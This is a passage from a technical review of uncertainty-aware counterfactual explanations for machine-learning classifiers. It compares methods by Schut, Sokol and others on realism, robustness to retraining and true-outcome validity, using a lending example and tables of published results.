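Schut and colleagues tested their search on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on two tabular datasets. The Breast Cancer dataset contains measurements of cells from benign and malignant tumours, and the Boston Housing dataset describes suburbs with house prices above or below the median. They used ensembles of 50 networks for the digits and 20 for the tabular data. They compared their search with other methods, including the original JSMA and a method by Van Looveren and Klaise that pulls each candidate towards a prototype, a typical member of the desired class.

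The IM1 score measures realism using two autoencoders, one for the desired class and one for the original class. It is the first autoencoder's squared error in reconstructing the counterfactual, divided by the second's. A score below 1 means that the counterfactual looks more like the desired class than the original one. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. Lower is better for both measures, and the figures below are averages over 100 test inputs and ten random seeds.

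| Data set | Method | IM1 | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| MNIST | Prototype method | 1.12 | 47.7 |
| MNIST | Schut and colleagues | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| Breast Cancer | JSMA | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Breast Cancer | Prototype method | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| Breast Cancer | Schut and colleagues | 0.89 | 2.57 |
| Boston Housing | JSMA | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Boston Housing | Prototype method | 2.55 | 0.73 |
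| Boston Housing | Schut and colleagues | 0.85 | 1.47 |

The new search had the best IM1 on all three data sets, but its changes were at least twice as large as JSMA's. Its lead over the prototype method is less certain, because Van Looveren and Klaise had reported an IM1 score for that method on the Breast Cancer data that did not differ significantly from Schut and colleagues' own. Schut and colleagues could not reproduce that score, even with the original code, settings and test set size.

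IM1 also has a weakness as a measure of realism because it is a ratio. Errors of 8 and 10 give a score of 0.8, and so do errors of 0.08 and 0.10, so a counterfactual that neither autoencoder can rebuild may still score well. Schut and colleagues checked that IM1 distinguishes real digits from images in another collection of handwritten characters, and they rejected a related score, IM2, because it failed this check. They had no separate measure of ambiguity, so the experiments mainly test the part of their proposal about realism.

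On MNIST, IM1 improved as the ensemble grew to about ten networks and then levelled off, probably because the uncertainty estimates stopped improving. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, so that the networks learn to classify them correctly. It also improved IM1, but the counterfactuals changed more features.

In the bachelor's thesis *How Does Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Correlate with the Plausibility of Counterfactual Explanations*, Nikolov (2024) points out that Schut and colleagues used uncertainty together with adversarial training, so the effect of uncertainty alone is unclear. Nikolov compares ordinary networks with versions that estimate uncertainty. The uncertainty-aware versions gave more plausible counterfactuals on MNIST but less plausible ones on the tabular data. The networks were small, with one hidden layer,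 so this is modest evidence, but the tabular data are the relevant case for a lender.

A newer test on tabular data also gave a less favourable result. Duell and colleagues ran Schut and colleagues' method on Adult Income, a set of census records, and found that 98.2% of its counterfactuals were valid, compared with 91.8% for QUCE, the path-based method described earlier. But it did worse than QUCE on average IM1 (1.94 against 0.96) and on a separate measure of implausibility. The IM1 scores had a standard deviation of 2.38, so a minority of very poor counterfactuals may account for much of the difference. The search can evidently reach the desired class with high confidence and still produce an unrealistic record.

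### High confidence far from the data

The argument for dropping the entropy term applies only to the optimum, where the desired class has a probability of exactly 1. A standard neural classifier never quite reaches that value, so every search stops before the optimum. With more than two classes, TU can rise during part of the search, as in the earlier three-class example, but a threshold of 0.99 still keeps it low at the end.

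A more serious gap is that a point far from all data can also receive a probability near 1. Suppose the lender's ensemble consists of five linear models that place the decision boundary at incomes of £43,000, £44,000, £45,000, £46,000 and £47,000. They disagree a little about an applicant who earns £45,000. At £500,000, all five give a probability of almost 1, so AU and EU are both close to zero, even if the lender has never had a borrower who earned more than £100,000. Sokol and colleagues explain that this is built into linear models, whose predictions become more certain with distance from the boundary. More flexible models can be less certain where data are sparse, but the search avoids those regions only if the ensemble's predictions are uncertain there.

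Schut and colleagues tested whether their ensembles do this by comparing the predictive entropy for real records from the Breast Cancer data with the entropy for made-up records drawn from a normal distribution. The entropy of a single network without adversarial training did not separate the two, whereas that of an ensemble of 50 adversarially trained networks clearly did. This is encouraging, but a counterfactual search looks for inputs that make the ensemble confident, rather than picking them at random. If the ensemble is wrongly confident anywhere within reach, the search may well end there. An adversarial attack exploits the same weakness in a single model.

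### Separate terms for AU and EU

Sokol and colleagues calculate AU and EU explicitly during the search and bring them in at different stages. At each step, their algorithm samples points from a ball around the current candidate and adds up the EU of those points to give EU_B and their AU to give AU_B. Writing p for the candidate's predicted probability of the desired class, the version with distance maximises

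log p − λ₁ exp(EU_B)  if p < 0.5

log p − λ₁ exp(EU_B) − λ₂ exp(AU_B) − λ₂(‖x − x′‖₁ + ‖x − x′‖₂)  if p ≥ 0.5

In the first stage, the search moves towards the desired class and avoids regions where the models disagree. It doesn't penalise AU yet, because it usually has to pass through a region of mixed outcomes to cross the boundary. After crossing, it also penalises AU and distance from the factual input. The last term measures this distance as the sum of the absolute differences plus the straight-line distance. At each step, the algorithm uses the gradients at the candidate and at the sampled points to move the candidate slightly in the direction that raises the score. It stops when p reaches a chosen target or the steps run out.

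The logarithm pulls the search strongly towards the desired class at first and weakly later. Under the simple income model, an extra £1,000 raises log p by about 0.19 at £30,000, 0.10 at £45,000 and 0.01 at £60,000. Sokol and colleagues put the uncertainties inside exponentials so that log p doesn't outweigh them in the early steps. The exponentials also give a large EU an especially strong influence. The weight λ₂ applies to both AU and distance, so a user can't make low AU more important without also making a short distance more important.

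A second version of the explainer uses only uncertainty. It replaces the distance term with a reward for the highest AU found anywhere in the ball, and applies this reward in both stages. High AU near the candidate suggests that the decision boundary is close, and a counterfactual near the boundary is often near the factual input. But the boundary can extend a long way, and uncertainty can't be used to find the part closest to the applicant. In a separate test, Sokol and colleagues tried to find similar counterfactuals by requiring high TU. On the breast cancer data, those counterfactuals were on average 28,864 from the nearest real example, compared with 833 when the search only maximised the predicted probability.

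### How close the counterfactuals come to real examples

The experiments used nine tabular data sets. The ensemble had 20 neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, and was trained with DARE, a method that regularises the networks' weights to give better uncertainty estimates. With two other kinds of ensemble, the estimates of epistemic uncertainty were much lower and had little effect on the search. Sokol and colleagues compared their explainer with four others, including FACE, which picks its counterfactuals from the training data; DICE, which aims for diverse sets of counterfactuals; and CLUE. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) describes CLUE as searching a generative model's compressed space for a nearby input with lower uncertainty. CLUE returned results on only one of the nine data sets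 in the DARE experiments.

Invalidity here is 1 minus the predicted probability of the desired class, so it measures the classifier's confidence as well as whether the class changed. Plausibility is the distance to the nearest real example. Lower is better for both. The table gives the results for FACE and both versions of the uncertainty-based explainer on three of the data sets. FICO contains credit records, and titanic contains records of passengers and whether they survived.

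| Data set | Method | Invalidity | Distance from the factual input | Distance from the nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | FACE | 0.396 | 2.3 | 0 |
| FICO | Uncertainty only | 0.021 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| FICO | Uncertainty and distance | 0.342 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| titanic | FACE | 0.489 | 2.6 | 0 |
| titanic | Uncertainty only | 0.007 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| titanic | Uncertainty and distance | 0.490 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
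| cancer | FACE | 0.299 | 2.2 | 0 |
| cancer | Uncertainty only | 0.032 | 782.3 | 780.4 |
| cancer | Uncertainty and distance | 0.014 | 755.0 | 753.6 |

On the Titanic data set, the uncertainty-only version reached an average predicted probability of 99.3%, but its counterfactuals were 55.7 units from the nearest real passenger. Adding the distance term reduced this distance to 0.4 and the average probability to 51%. The distance term brought counterfactuals closer to real examples on all nine data sets and lowered the predicted probability on eight.

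The uncertainty-only version has low invalidity partly because its search maximises log p and the invalidity score is 1 − p. A method that stops as soon as it crosses the boundary will score about 0.5 even if every counterfactual is valid. Growing Spheres, another of the compared methods, searches outward from the factual input until it finds the desired class. It scored between 0.47 and 0.50 on seven of the eight data sets for which it gave results. The difference in scores therefore mostly reflects how far beyond the boundary each method is designed to go. Sokol and colleagues also chose the settings of FACE, CLUE and their own explainer by average performance on the same six measures they reported.

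The cancer results show that a counterfactual can have high confidence without being far from real examples. DICE reached an average probability of 95.4% with counterfactuals only 0.8 from the nearest real example, while the uncertainty-based explainer ended hundreds of units away even with the distance term. One possible reason is that this term has no effect until p reaches 0.5. If a single step takes the candidate from below 0.5 to above the target probability, the search stops before the term takes effect.

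### Testing the EU constraint by itself

The explainer combines several goals, so its results can't show what each contributes. Sokol and colleagues therefore also ran searches that maximised the predicted probability with one requirement at a time. As mentioned earlier, they concluded from the pooled results that requiring low EU brings counterfactuals closer to real examples than maximising the probability alone. The separate results below support this much less strongly. "Low EU in the ball" means a low average EU over points around the counterfactual.

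| Data set | Distance: probability alone | Distance: low EU at the point | Distance: low EU in the ball | Invalidity: probability alone | Invalidity: low EU at the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 13.8 | 31.6 | 13.6 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| cancer | 833.2 | 863.3 | 824.4 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| churn | 12.2 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| COMPAS | 7.9 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 0.016 | 0.155 |
| diabetes | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.030 | 0.358 |
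| FICO | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| home | 101.9 | 153.8 | 104.8 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| housing | 28.5 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| titanic | 63.9 | 5.0 | 29.6 | 0.001 | 0.442 |

Requiring low EU at the point brought the counterfactuals closer to real examples on only three of the nine data sets: diabetes, housing and titanic. On bank it more than doubled the distance. When the data sets were pooled, the median distance was slightly lower with the requirement (13.3 against 13.8), but the mean was slightly higher (123.6 against 118.6).

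The two large improvements came with a large loss of validity. On titanic, invalidity rose from 0.001 to 0.442, so the average probability of the desired class fell from 99.9% to 55.8%. On diabetes, it fell from 97% to 64%. The titanic counterfactuals were also much closer to the factual input, at a distance of 7 instead of 67. The EU requirement may have led the search to better-supported records or only kept the search from going far. In either case, a counterfactual with low EU and a probability of 56% is still uncertain, and as with counterfactual A, nearly all of that uncertainty is aleatoric.

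Averaging EU over the ball gave a better compromise. It reduced the distance on six of the nine data sets, mostly by small amounts. On titanic it more than halved the distance while the average probability stayed at 94%. This supports the earlier case for measuring EU around a counterfactual as well as at the counterfactual itself.

Requiring low AU instead made the counterfactuals less realistic, moving them further from real examples on all nine data sets. On titanic, the distance rose from 63.9 to 201.5. A search can lower AU by finding people whose outcomes are more consistent, but also by moving to regions where the models extrapolate confidently. In those regions, low AU is weak evidence that a real person with those features would have the desired outcome, because the models had no comparable people to learn from.

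### The objection to distance

Sokol and colleagues reply that generic measures of distance are flawed. The right measure depends on the application, and one that doesn't match how the model treats similar cases can give good counterfactuals poor scores. Distance is also symmetric, so growing ten years older and ten years younger count as equal changes. They add that using the same flawed measure to generate and evaluate counterfactuals can produce misleading results.

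The measure in these experiments divides each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, a typical distance from the median. This can exaggerate differences in skewed features. Suppose most borrowers have little in savings, so the median absolute deviation is only £500. If the nearest record to counterfactual B has the same income but no savings, B's £80,000 in savings counts as 160 deviations. With income and savings as the only features, the formula averages the two differences and halves the result, which gives a distance of 40. That isn't far below the 55.7 on titanic, although B is unusual only in its savings and might be a good borrower.

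But the objection doesn't explain all of the results. On the cancer data, DICE's counterfactuals were within 0.8 of a real example, while the uncertainty-based ones were hundreds of units away by the same measure. Confidence in the desired class was similar for both. Skewed features could inflate the larger figure, but the uncertainty-based counterfactuals would still have far more extreme values than DICE's. The distance-aware explainer also has the problem that Sokol and colleagues warn about, since it minimises a generic distance and is then credited for scoring well on measures built from distance. And if the measure is too flawed to be evidence against the EU constraint on six data sets, its results on the other three aren't evidence for the constraint either.

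As an alternative, Sokol and colleagues outline a measure based on how likely one record is to turn into another. The search would draw several candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around the current record, keep the one with the highest probability of the desired class, and repeat from there until the predicted class changes. The distribution could make income and savings tend to rise together and leave a fixed feature almost unchanged. A lender would then consider how likely an applicant is to move from one record to another, rather than how far apart the records are. They illustrate the procedure with a toy example and leave its development to future research.

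## Testing counterfactuals against retrained models and real outcomes

The searches described so far aimed for confident predictions and closeness to real examples. Neither guarantees that the lender's next model will accept the applicant, or that she would repay. To find out whether AU and EU can predict these failures, a researcher would need to:

- generate counterfactuals for many rejected people and compute AU and EU at each one;
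- keep the counterfactuals fixed, and either retrain the model several times and count how many new models reject each one, or find out its true outcome;
- compare the failure rates of counterfactuals with high and low scores.

Suppose that 40 of 100 counterfactuals fail after retraining. If EU were unrelated to failure, the 50 with the highest EU would contain about 20 of the failures. If they contain 32 instead, 64% of them fail, compared with 16% of the other 50. A lender could then avoid most failures by withholding those 50 high-EU counterfactuals.

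The comparison should also account for the predicted probability. With two classes, TU depends only on the average probability, so if counterfactuals with high TU failed more often, that would only confirm that points near the decision boundary are fragile. Splitting TU into its aleatoric and epistemic parts is worthwhile if EU predicts failure among counterfactuals with about the same average probability. Counterfactuals A and B both have an average of 60%, but if the retrained models resemble the ensemble's members, nearly all of them should accept A and about two in five should reject B.

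The retrained models must be separate from the ensemble that supplied the scores, or the same predictions would be used both to make the forecast and to check it. The researcher must also specify what kind of retraining to test, because no score can predict whether a counterfactual will stay valid under every possible change to the model. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) proved in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* that for any ensemble of decision trees, there is another that makes all of the first one's counterfactuals invalid. Each of the studies below carries out part of the test.

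### Adding noise to the data

Christodoulou and Sun (2026), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, varied the amount of uncertainty. They generated about 100,000 counterfactuals on six synthetic datasets and three real ones. They used four types of classifier (ordinary logistic regression, Bayesian logistic regression, random forests and neural networks) and four search methods, including DICE and NICE, which uses neighbouring records in the data. To raise aleatoric uncertainty, they added random noise to the features and flipped some labels, in steps that each lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount. At each step they trained new models, generated new counterfactuals for the same people, and measured how far these had moved from the counterfactuals at the lowest noise level.

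On Adult Income, the median change for random forests with NICE rose 28%, from 36 to 46, as accuracy fell 4%, from 0.83 to 0.80. (The paper gives the increase as about 22%, which comes from dividing by 46 instead of 36.) Christodoulou and Sun call the effect disproportionate, but the two percentages are hard to compare. About 76% of the people in Adult Income belong to the larger class, so a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of about 0.76. A drop of three points may therefore be a large part of what the random forest had learned.

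Individual counterfactuals could move a lot as noise increased. For one 28-year-old, logistic regression with DICE proposed a capital gain of 40,640 at the lowest noise level, then 61,569, 82,140 and 81,960 at the next three. The proposed ages were 25, 25, 61 and 19. Some of this movement probably comes from the random search that Christodoulou and Sun used with DICE. On the first synthetic dataset at low noise, DICE's counterfactuals for logistic regression moved by a median of 82% of their original size, while the median movement for NICE with the same type of classifier was zero.

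The study measures how far counterfactuals move, which doesn't show whether the old ones still work. Suppose the invented lender's boundary shifts from £45,000 to £46,000. The nearest counterfactual moves by £1,000, and an applicant who has reached £45,000 no longer gets the loan. If the boundary shifts to £44,000, the counterfactual moves by the same amount, but she still gets the loan.

Christodoulou and Sun also don't calculate AU or EU at each counterfactual. Each noise level applies to a whole dataset, so the results can show that noisier data make counterfactuals less stable on average, but not whose counterfactuals are at risk. The simulations in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) have the same limitation, although they do measure failure. Greater uncertainty in these simulations made recommendations less likely to work from the first time steps, even when the data distribution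 did not change over time.

For their "epistemic" condition, Christodoulou and Sun used one synthetic dataset and either left out some numerical features or added non-Gaussian noise. The counterfactuals were mostly stable and shifted only slightly. This is weak evidence that EU matters little, because neither change reduces the number of records, which is the most direct way to raise EU, and it is debatable whether omitting a feature raises EU at all.

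Their Bayesian logistic regression is more informative about EU. They searched for counterfactuals using the full distribution over models, then using only its mean, and got very similar results. With thousands of records and such a simple type of model, the plausible models may have been too alike for the full distribution to make a difference.

The study gives a good reason to test counterfactuals separately from the classifier, because a more accurate model's counterfactuals can be less stable. At the highest noise levels on Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records, random forests were more accurate than neural networks, but the random forests' NICE counterfactuals had moved further.

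### Models that differ only in their random seed

A lender can get a different model by retraining on the same data with a new random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices most training procedures make, such as a network's starting weights. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) points out that for randomised ensembles such as random forests, retraining with a new seed always creates some uncertainty. Since the data and the noise in the outcomes are identical, any disagreement between the resulting models is epistemic.

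Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, generated counterfactuals for one model and checked them on others with about the same overall error. They concluded that the choice of generating model looked "almost arbitrary". According to König and colleagues, they also found that counterfactuals close to the data stayed valid more often than standard ones, as one would expect if epistemic uncertainty is lower there. Black, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested two causes of disagreement between models separately. They trained 100 models with new random starting points and another 100 whose training data each differed from the original's by one record, then measured how many counterfactuals became invalid.

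A more recent bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models* (Emekçi, 2026), tests the effect of changing only the seed. Emekçi trained five XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a diabetes patient would return to hospital within 30 days. All five used the same data and settings. DICE generated three counterfactuals per model for each of 50 patients, 750 in total.

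On average, a counterfactual was valid for 64.75% of the five models, meaning that they predicted no early return to hospital. This figure includes the model that the counterfactual came from. Every counterfactual was valid for at least one model, presumably its own. If so, it was valid for the other four about 56% of the time. All five models predicted no early return for 26.5% of the counterfactuals.

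Emekçi included only patients whom all five models had correctly predicted to return. The models therefore agreed on the class of every factual input, but they disagreed at the counterfactuals, which is a good reason to measure EU there. Their counterfactuals also tended to change different features, even though only four features could change. In at least half of the pairs of counterfactuals from different models, the two shared at most a third of the features that either changed. When counterfactuals from several models changed the same feature, about 81% of the changes were in the more common direction.

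Emekçi did not calculate AU or EU, but the same design could test them if the scores came from an additional set of models. Emekçi's models were also weak, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5, so many patients may have been close to the decision boundary, where small differences between models matter most.

Counterfactuals can fail after retraining even when the classifier is accurate. When Kostrzewa and Zięba changed only the random seed, just half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid on a breast cancer dataset where the networks had a balanced accuracy of 97%. Across their four datasets, a new seed reversed 4.6% of ordinary test predictions, while adding new records reversed 2.2%.

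### Does agreement within an ensemble predict survival?

Kostrzewa and Zięba don't calculate AU or EU either, but two methods in their benchmark select counterfactuals using related scores. BetaRCE trains 32 models on resampled data and keeps a candidate only if there is 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models would accept it. With 32 models, this means all of them must accept it. RobX, which Dutta and colleagues developed, uses only the current model. It samples points around the candidate and subtracts the standard deviation of their predicted probabilities from the average. In the version shown here, this score must be at least as high as that of a typical real record that the model accepts.

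The table gives the share of valid counterfactuals that stayed valid after the model changed, averaged over eight kinds of change. The distance from the factual input is in brackets. The nearest-neighbour method returns a nearby real record.

| Data set | Wachter and colleagues' method | Nearest neighbour | BetaRCE | RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 67.8% (1.16) | 94.8% (1.55) | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.9% (1.92) |
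| Diabetes | 58.6% (0.45) | 85.9% (1.20) | 99.3% (1.13) | 100.0% (1.36) |
| Wine Quality | 60.2% (0.31) | 82.0% (0.72) | 97.1% (0.53) | 99.9% (0.80) |
| HELOC | 52.1% (0.44) | 83.1% (0.86) | 97.8% (0.92) | 100.0% (0.96) |

The nearest-neighbour counterfactuals are real records, so they are perfectly plausible, yet up to 18% of them failed. On Diabetes and Wine Quality, BetaRCE's counterfactuals were closer to the factual inputs than the nearest neighbours and survived more often. Agreement among the 32 models therefore seems to provide information about survival that distance and plausibility do not.

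This information also applied to kinds of change that the 32 models did not represent. The models had the same random starting point and differed only in their training data, but on every dataset, more than 91% of BetaRCE's counterfactuals survived each kind of change, including new seeds and new architectures. Robustness to one kind of change does not always carry over to others this well. On Breast Cancer, a method built to withstand small changes to a network's weights kept 94% of its counterfactuals under such changes but only 11% under a new seed.

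These results support the use of model disagreement, but they don't show that EU adds information beyond the predicted probability, because a candidate that all 32 models accept will usually also have a high average probability. RobX had higher survival rates without a second model by requiring high confidence around the candidate, but its counterfactuals required larger changes on all four datasets.

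RobX's success also depends on how strict that requirement is. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* tested RobX with the lowest threshold that still gave valid counterfactuals on validation data. On HELOC with logistic regression, the counterfactuals remained valid for only 43% of retrained models. With the highest such threshold, they remained valid for almost all of them, but required changes more than three times as large.

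The paper's own method, CROCE, comes closer to testing TU. It trains 40 models on resampled data and aims for counterfactuals whose average probability of the desired class across those models meets a set minimum. The paper then checks the counterfactuals on 30 new models trained on records not used for the first 40. On HELOC with neural networks, the share of new models that assigned the desired class to a counterfactual rose from 92.9% at a minimum of 0.7 to 96.6% at 0.8 and 97.7% at 0.9. The counterfactuals also changed the input 48% more at 0.9 than at 0.7.

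A comparison method designed to produce plausible counterfactuals without using the 40 models reached only 65.4%. Its counterfactuals were about as close to real examples as CROCE's at the lowest setting, which again suggests that plausibility alone is not enough. However, CROCE's counterfactuals required changes about a fifth larger, so some of the difference may come from their being further past the boundary.

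CROCE's results suggest that counterfactuals with lower TU tend to survive better, but the results don't separate AU from EU. The paper describes the minimum as the fraction of models that must agree. However, counterfactuals A and B would both meet a minimum of 0.6, even though all five models agree about A and not about B. Testing whether EU matters would require comparing the survival of counterfactuals like these.

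*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses a plot of ensemble votes along the path to a counterfactual to check that the path crosses an unstable region. The plot shows the share of samples that most models assign to each class at each of five stages. The classes are mixed in the middle stages and more uniform at both ends. But the same pattern would appear if the models agreed about every sample and some samples crossed the boundary earlier than others, so the plot is not good evidence that the models disagree.

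### Molecules whose true outcome a computer can calculate

True-outcome validity is harder to test because the case a counterfactual describes may not exist. Nobody can look up whether the refused applicant would have repaid if she had earned more. Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2026), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction Through Uncertainty Quantification*, avoided this difficulty by studying logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The chemistry program RDKit uses a fixed rule to calculate a version of logP from a molecule's structure, so it can provide the true value for any valid molecule.

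They trained neural networks to predict logP from a molecule's atoms and bonds, using a collection of about 11,000 molecules. For each test molecule, they listed every chemically valid molecule that differed by a single edit, such as adding or replacing an atom. They used the ten with the largest change in predicted logP as counterfactuals.

LogP is a number rather than a class, so predictions can't be classified simply as right or wrong. Teufel and colleagues therefore define truthfulness using prediction errors. For a molecule with true value y and predicted value ŷ, the error is ε = |y − ŷ| and the error interval runs from y − ε to y + ε. A counterfactual is truthful if its interval doesn't overlap that of the original molecule.

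For example, suppose the original has a true logP of 2.0 and a predicted logP of 2.1, so its interval is 1.9 to 2.1. A counterfactual with a true logP of 3.0 and a predicted logP of 3.5 has the interval 2.5 to 3.5 and is truthful. If its true logP were 2.4, its interval would be 1.3 to 3.5, and it would not be truthful because this overlaps the original's interval.

Teufel and colleagues compared three uncertainty estimates, using random numbers as a control. The first was the spread of predictions in an ensemble of three networks. The second was mean-variance estimation, in which a network predicts both the value and the variance of its error. The third combined the two. They set a cutoff that only the 20% of ordinary test molecules with the lowest uncertainty would pass, and removed all counterfactuals above it. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the gain.

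| Uncertainty estimate | Truthful before filtering | Gain from filtering (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 95% | 0 ± 5 |
| Mean-variance estimation | 77% | 9 ± 5 |
| Ensemble | 94% | 4 ± 5 |
| Both combined | 95% | 5 ± 2 |

Filtering with the combined estimate gained 5 points, which removed nearly all of the untruthful counterfactuals. The gain for the ensemble alone was smaller than its variation between runs, so it is less certain. Mean-variance estimation had the largest gain, but only about 86% of its counterfactuals were truthful after filtering, a smaller share than the ensemble had before filtering. In this experiment, using a more accurate model mattered more than filtering the results of a less accurate one.

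The experiment is closer to a test of EU than a comparison of EU and AU. The ensemble's spread measures EU, and practitioners normally use a predicted variance to estimate AU. But RDKit always gives the same molecule the same logP, so the outcomes contain no noise, and the predicted variance probably reflects which kinds of molecules the network gets wrong. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether AU can identify counterfactuals with mixed outcomes.

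In separate experiments on ordinary molecules, Teufel and colleagues measured how much filtering reduces the mean prediction error, averaged over all possible cutoffs. When the test molecules resembled the training data, the reduction was roughly 22% for the ensemble and 28% for mean-variance estimation. When the test molecules had more extreme logP values than any in the training data, the reductions were 71% for the ensemble and 51% for mean-variance estimation. This fits the idea that disagreement between models is most useful far from the training data. For molecules with unfamiliar structures, though, the reductions were only 23% and 14%, so the benefit depends on how the molecules differ from the training data.

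Distance to the nearest training molecule correlated much more weakly with the prediction error. For the type of network they used in most experiments, the correlation was 0.07 or 0.20, depending on how they measured distance, compared with 0.51 for the ensemble. They attribute this to how hard it is to define a suitable distance between molecules.

Filtering helped least on laboratory measurements of lipophilicity, the same kind of property as logP, where it reduced the average error by about 10%. Teufel and colleagues suggest that measurement noise may be the reason. Loan repayment also involves a lot of chance, so filtering might help a lender less than it helped with logP.

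The filter also made mistakes on individual molecules. For benzoic acid, it removed a counterfactual with an unusual bond between oxygen and nitrogen, but kept an equally unusual counterfactual whose logP the model predicted badly. For aspirin, it removed the highest-ranked counterfactual even though the model's prediction was accurate. At the strictest cutoffs, every counterfactual the filter kept was truthful, but it kept only about 5% of all the counterfactuals.

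### Acceptance without improvement

Editing a molecule's structure changes its logP because the structure determines it, but a person's recorded features may only be signs of the outcome, so changing them may not change the outcome. König and colleagues therefore distinguish acceptance, which means that the model reverses its decision, from improvement, which means that the real-world state changes. The hospital visitor who takes cough drops achieves acceptance without improvement.

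Suppose that 2% of visitors without a cough and 40% of those with one are infected, and that the hospital has thousands of records of both groups. A visitor with a cough takes cough drops and no longer coughs at the entrance. Her chance of infection is still 40%, but every member of the hospital's ensemble now predicts 2%, so EU is close to zero and AU is only 0.141 bits.

In causal inference notation, the models estimate P(infected | no cough), the infection rate among people who happen to have no cough. The visitor needs P(infected | do(no cough)), the rate among people whose cough someone has suppressed. More data of the same kind would only make the first estimate more precise.

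König and colleagues propose recommending the action that takes the least effort while reaching a chosen probability of real improvement, which they calculate from a causal model. Their method recommends only actions that affect causes of the outcome, so it might suggest a vaccination but never cough drops, which only relieve a symptom. They prove that after such an action, the average predicted probability equals the probability of improvement among people who share the features that the action leaves unchanged. This requires an optimal model, no unmeasured common causes, and data that include people like those who have taken the action. Under these conditions, the predicted probability is a fair guide to the real outcome, and a low AU again means that the outcome is fairly predictable.

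The same result links improvement to acceptance. Let γ be the probability of improvement, t the decision threshold and η the probability of acceptance. Someone whom the model accepts has a predicted probability of at most 1, and someone whom it rejects has one of at most t. The average prediction, which equals γ, can therefore be no higher than η + (1 − η)t. Solving for η gives

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

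With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the model will accept at least 90% of the people who follow the recommendation. With γ = 0.75, this minimum falls to 50%.

In their simulations, König and colleagues also tested recommendations on other models fitted to the same data with similar accuracy. These models often rejected people who had followed standard counterfactuals, but they accepted people who had followed improvement-focused advice almost as often as the original model did. The simulations tested retraining with known true outcomes, but they did not score aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

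Improving the real outcome usually takes more effort than changing only the model's prediction. A programmer can add commits to a GitHub profile more easily than earn a degree, and might prefer to do that if it works. König and colleagues reply that guaranteeing acceptance for such a change commits the decision-maker to misclassifying people, while without a guarantee the person may make the change and still be rejected. The decision-maker could instead make the model rely less on features that people can manipulate, but these features often predict the outcome well, so the model may become less accurate. The largest practical obstacle to improvement-focused advice is that it requires causal knowledge, which is rarely available outside simulations.

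Emekçi's hospital counterfactuals show how easily the gap can arise in real data. They could change only four features, which were the length of the hospital stay and the numbers of laboratory tests, procedures and medications. All five models might predict that a patient with fewer laboratory tests will not return within 30 days. Healthier patients tend to need fewer tests, but cancelling tests would not make a patient healthier. To find out whether such a change works, a hospital would need to follow patients whose care it had changed, ideally in a randomised trial.

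## When the uncertainty estimates mislead

AU and EU both miss the case of the visitor who takes cough drops because neither measures what goes wrong there. In other cases one of them should reveal the problem, but the estimate is too low or indicates the wrong cause. The estimates depend on how the lender trains its ensemble, which type of model it uses and how it splits total uncertainty into AU and EU. A low estimate can therefore result from plentiful data or from a flaw in the method.

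### Ensemble members that are too alike

The members of an ensemble may agree only because the lender trained them in nearly the same way. Sokol and colleagues had this problem with a deep ensemble, one of the two alternatives to DARE that they tried. They trained its networks on differently shuffled copies of the same data, and the networks were so alike that EU was mostly close to 0 and nearly all of TU was AU. The table compares this ensemble with the DARE ensemble from the main experiments. One search only maximised the predicted probability, and the other also required low EU at the counterfactual.

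| Data set | Ensemble | Search | Invalidity | Distance from the factual input | Distance from the nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | DARE | Probability alone | 0.030 | 4.599 | 2.642 |
| diabetes | DARE | Low EU | 0.358 | 3.162 | 1.307 |
| diabetes | Deep | Probability alone | 0.044 | 3.173 | 1.383 |
| diabetes | Deep | Low EU | 0.044 | 3.173 | 1.383 |
| titanic | DARE | Probability alone | 0.001 | 66.537 | 63.873 |
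| titanic | DARE | Low EU | 0.442 | 7.052 | 5.025 |
| titanic | Deep | Probability alone | 0.040 | 36.003 | 31.924 |
| titanic | Deep | Low EU | 0.040 | 36.003 | 31.925 |

With the deep ensemble, requiring low epistemic uncertainty (EU) changed almost nothing, because EU was already low at every point the search reached. The counterfactuals for the Titanic dataset stayed about 32 units from the nearest real passenger, so their low EU did not mean they were close to real data.

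A lender can run the same comparison. If adding the EU requirement barely changes its counterfactuals, either its data are plentiful or its ensemble is insensitive. To find out which, the lender could remove a group of borrowers from the training data, such as everyone with savings above £50,000, retrain the ensemble, and calculate EU for the people it removed. If EU hardly rises, the ensemble can't detect this kind of gap in the data, and a low EU at counterfactual B would mean little.

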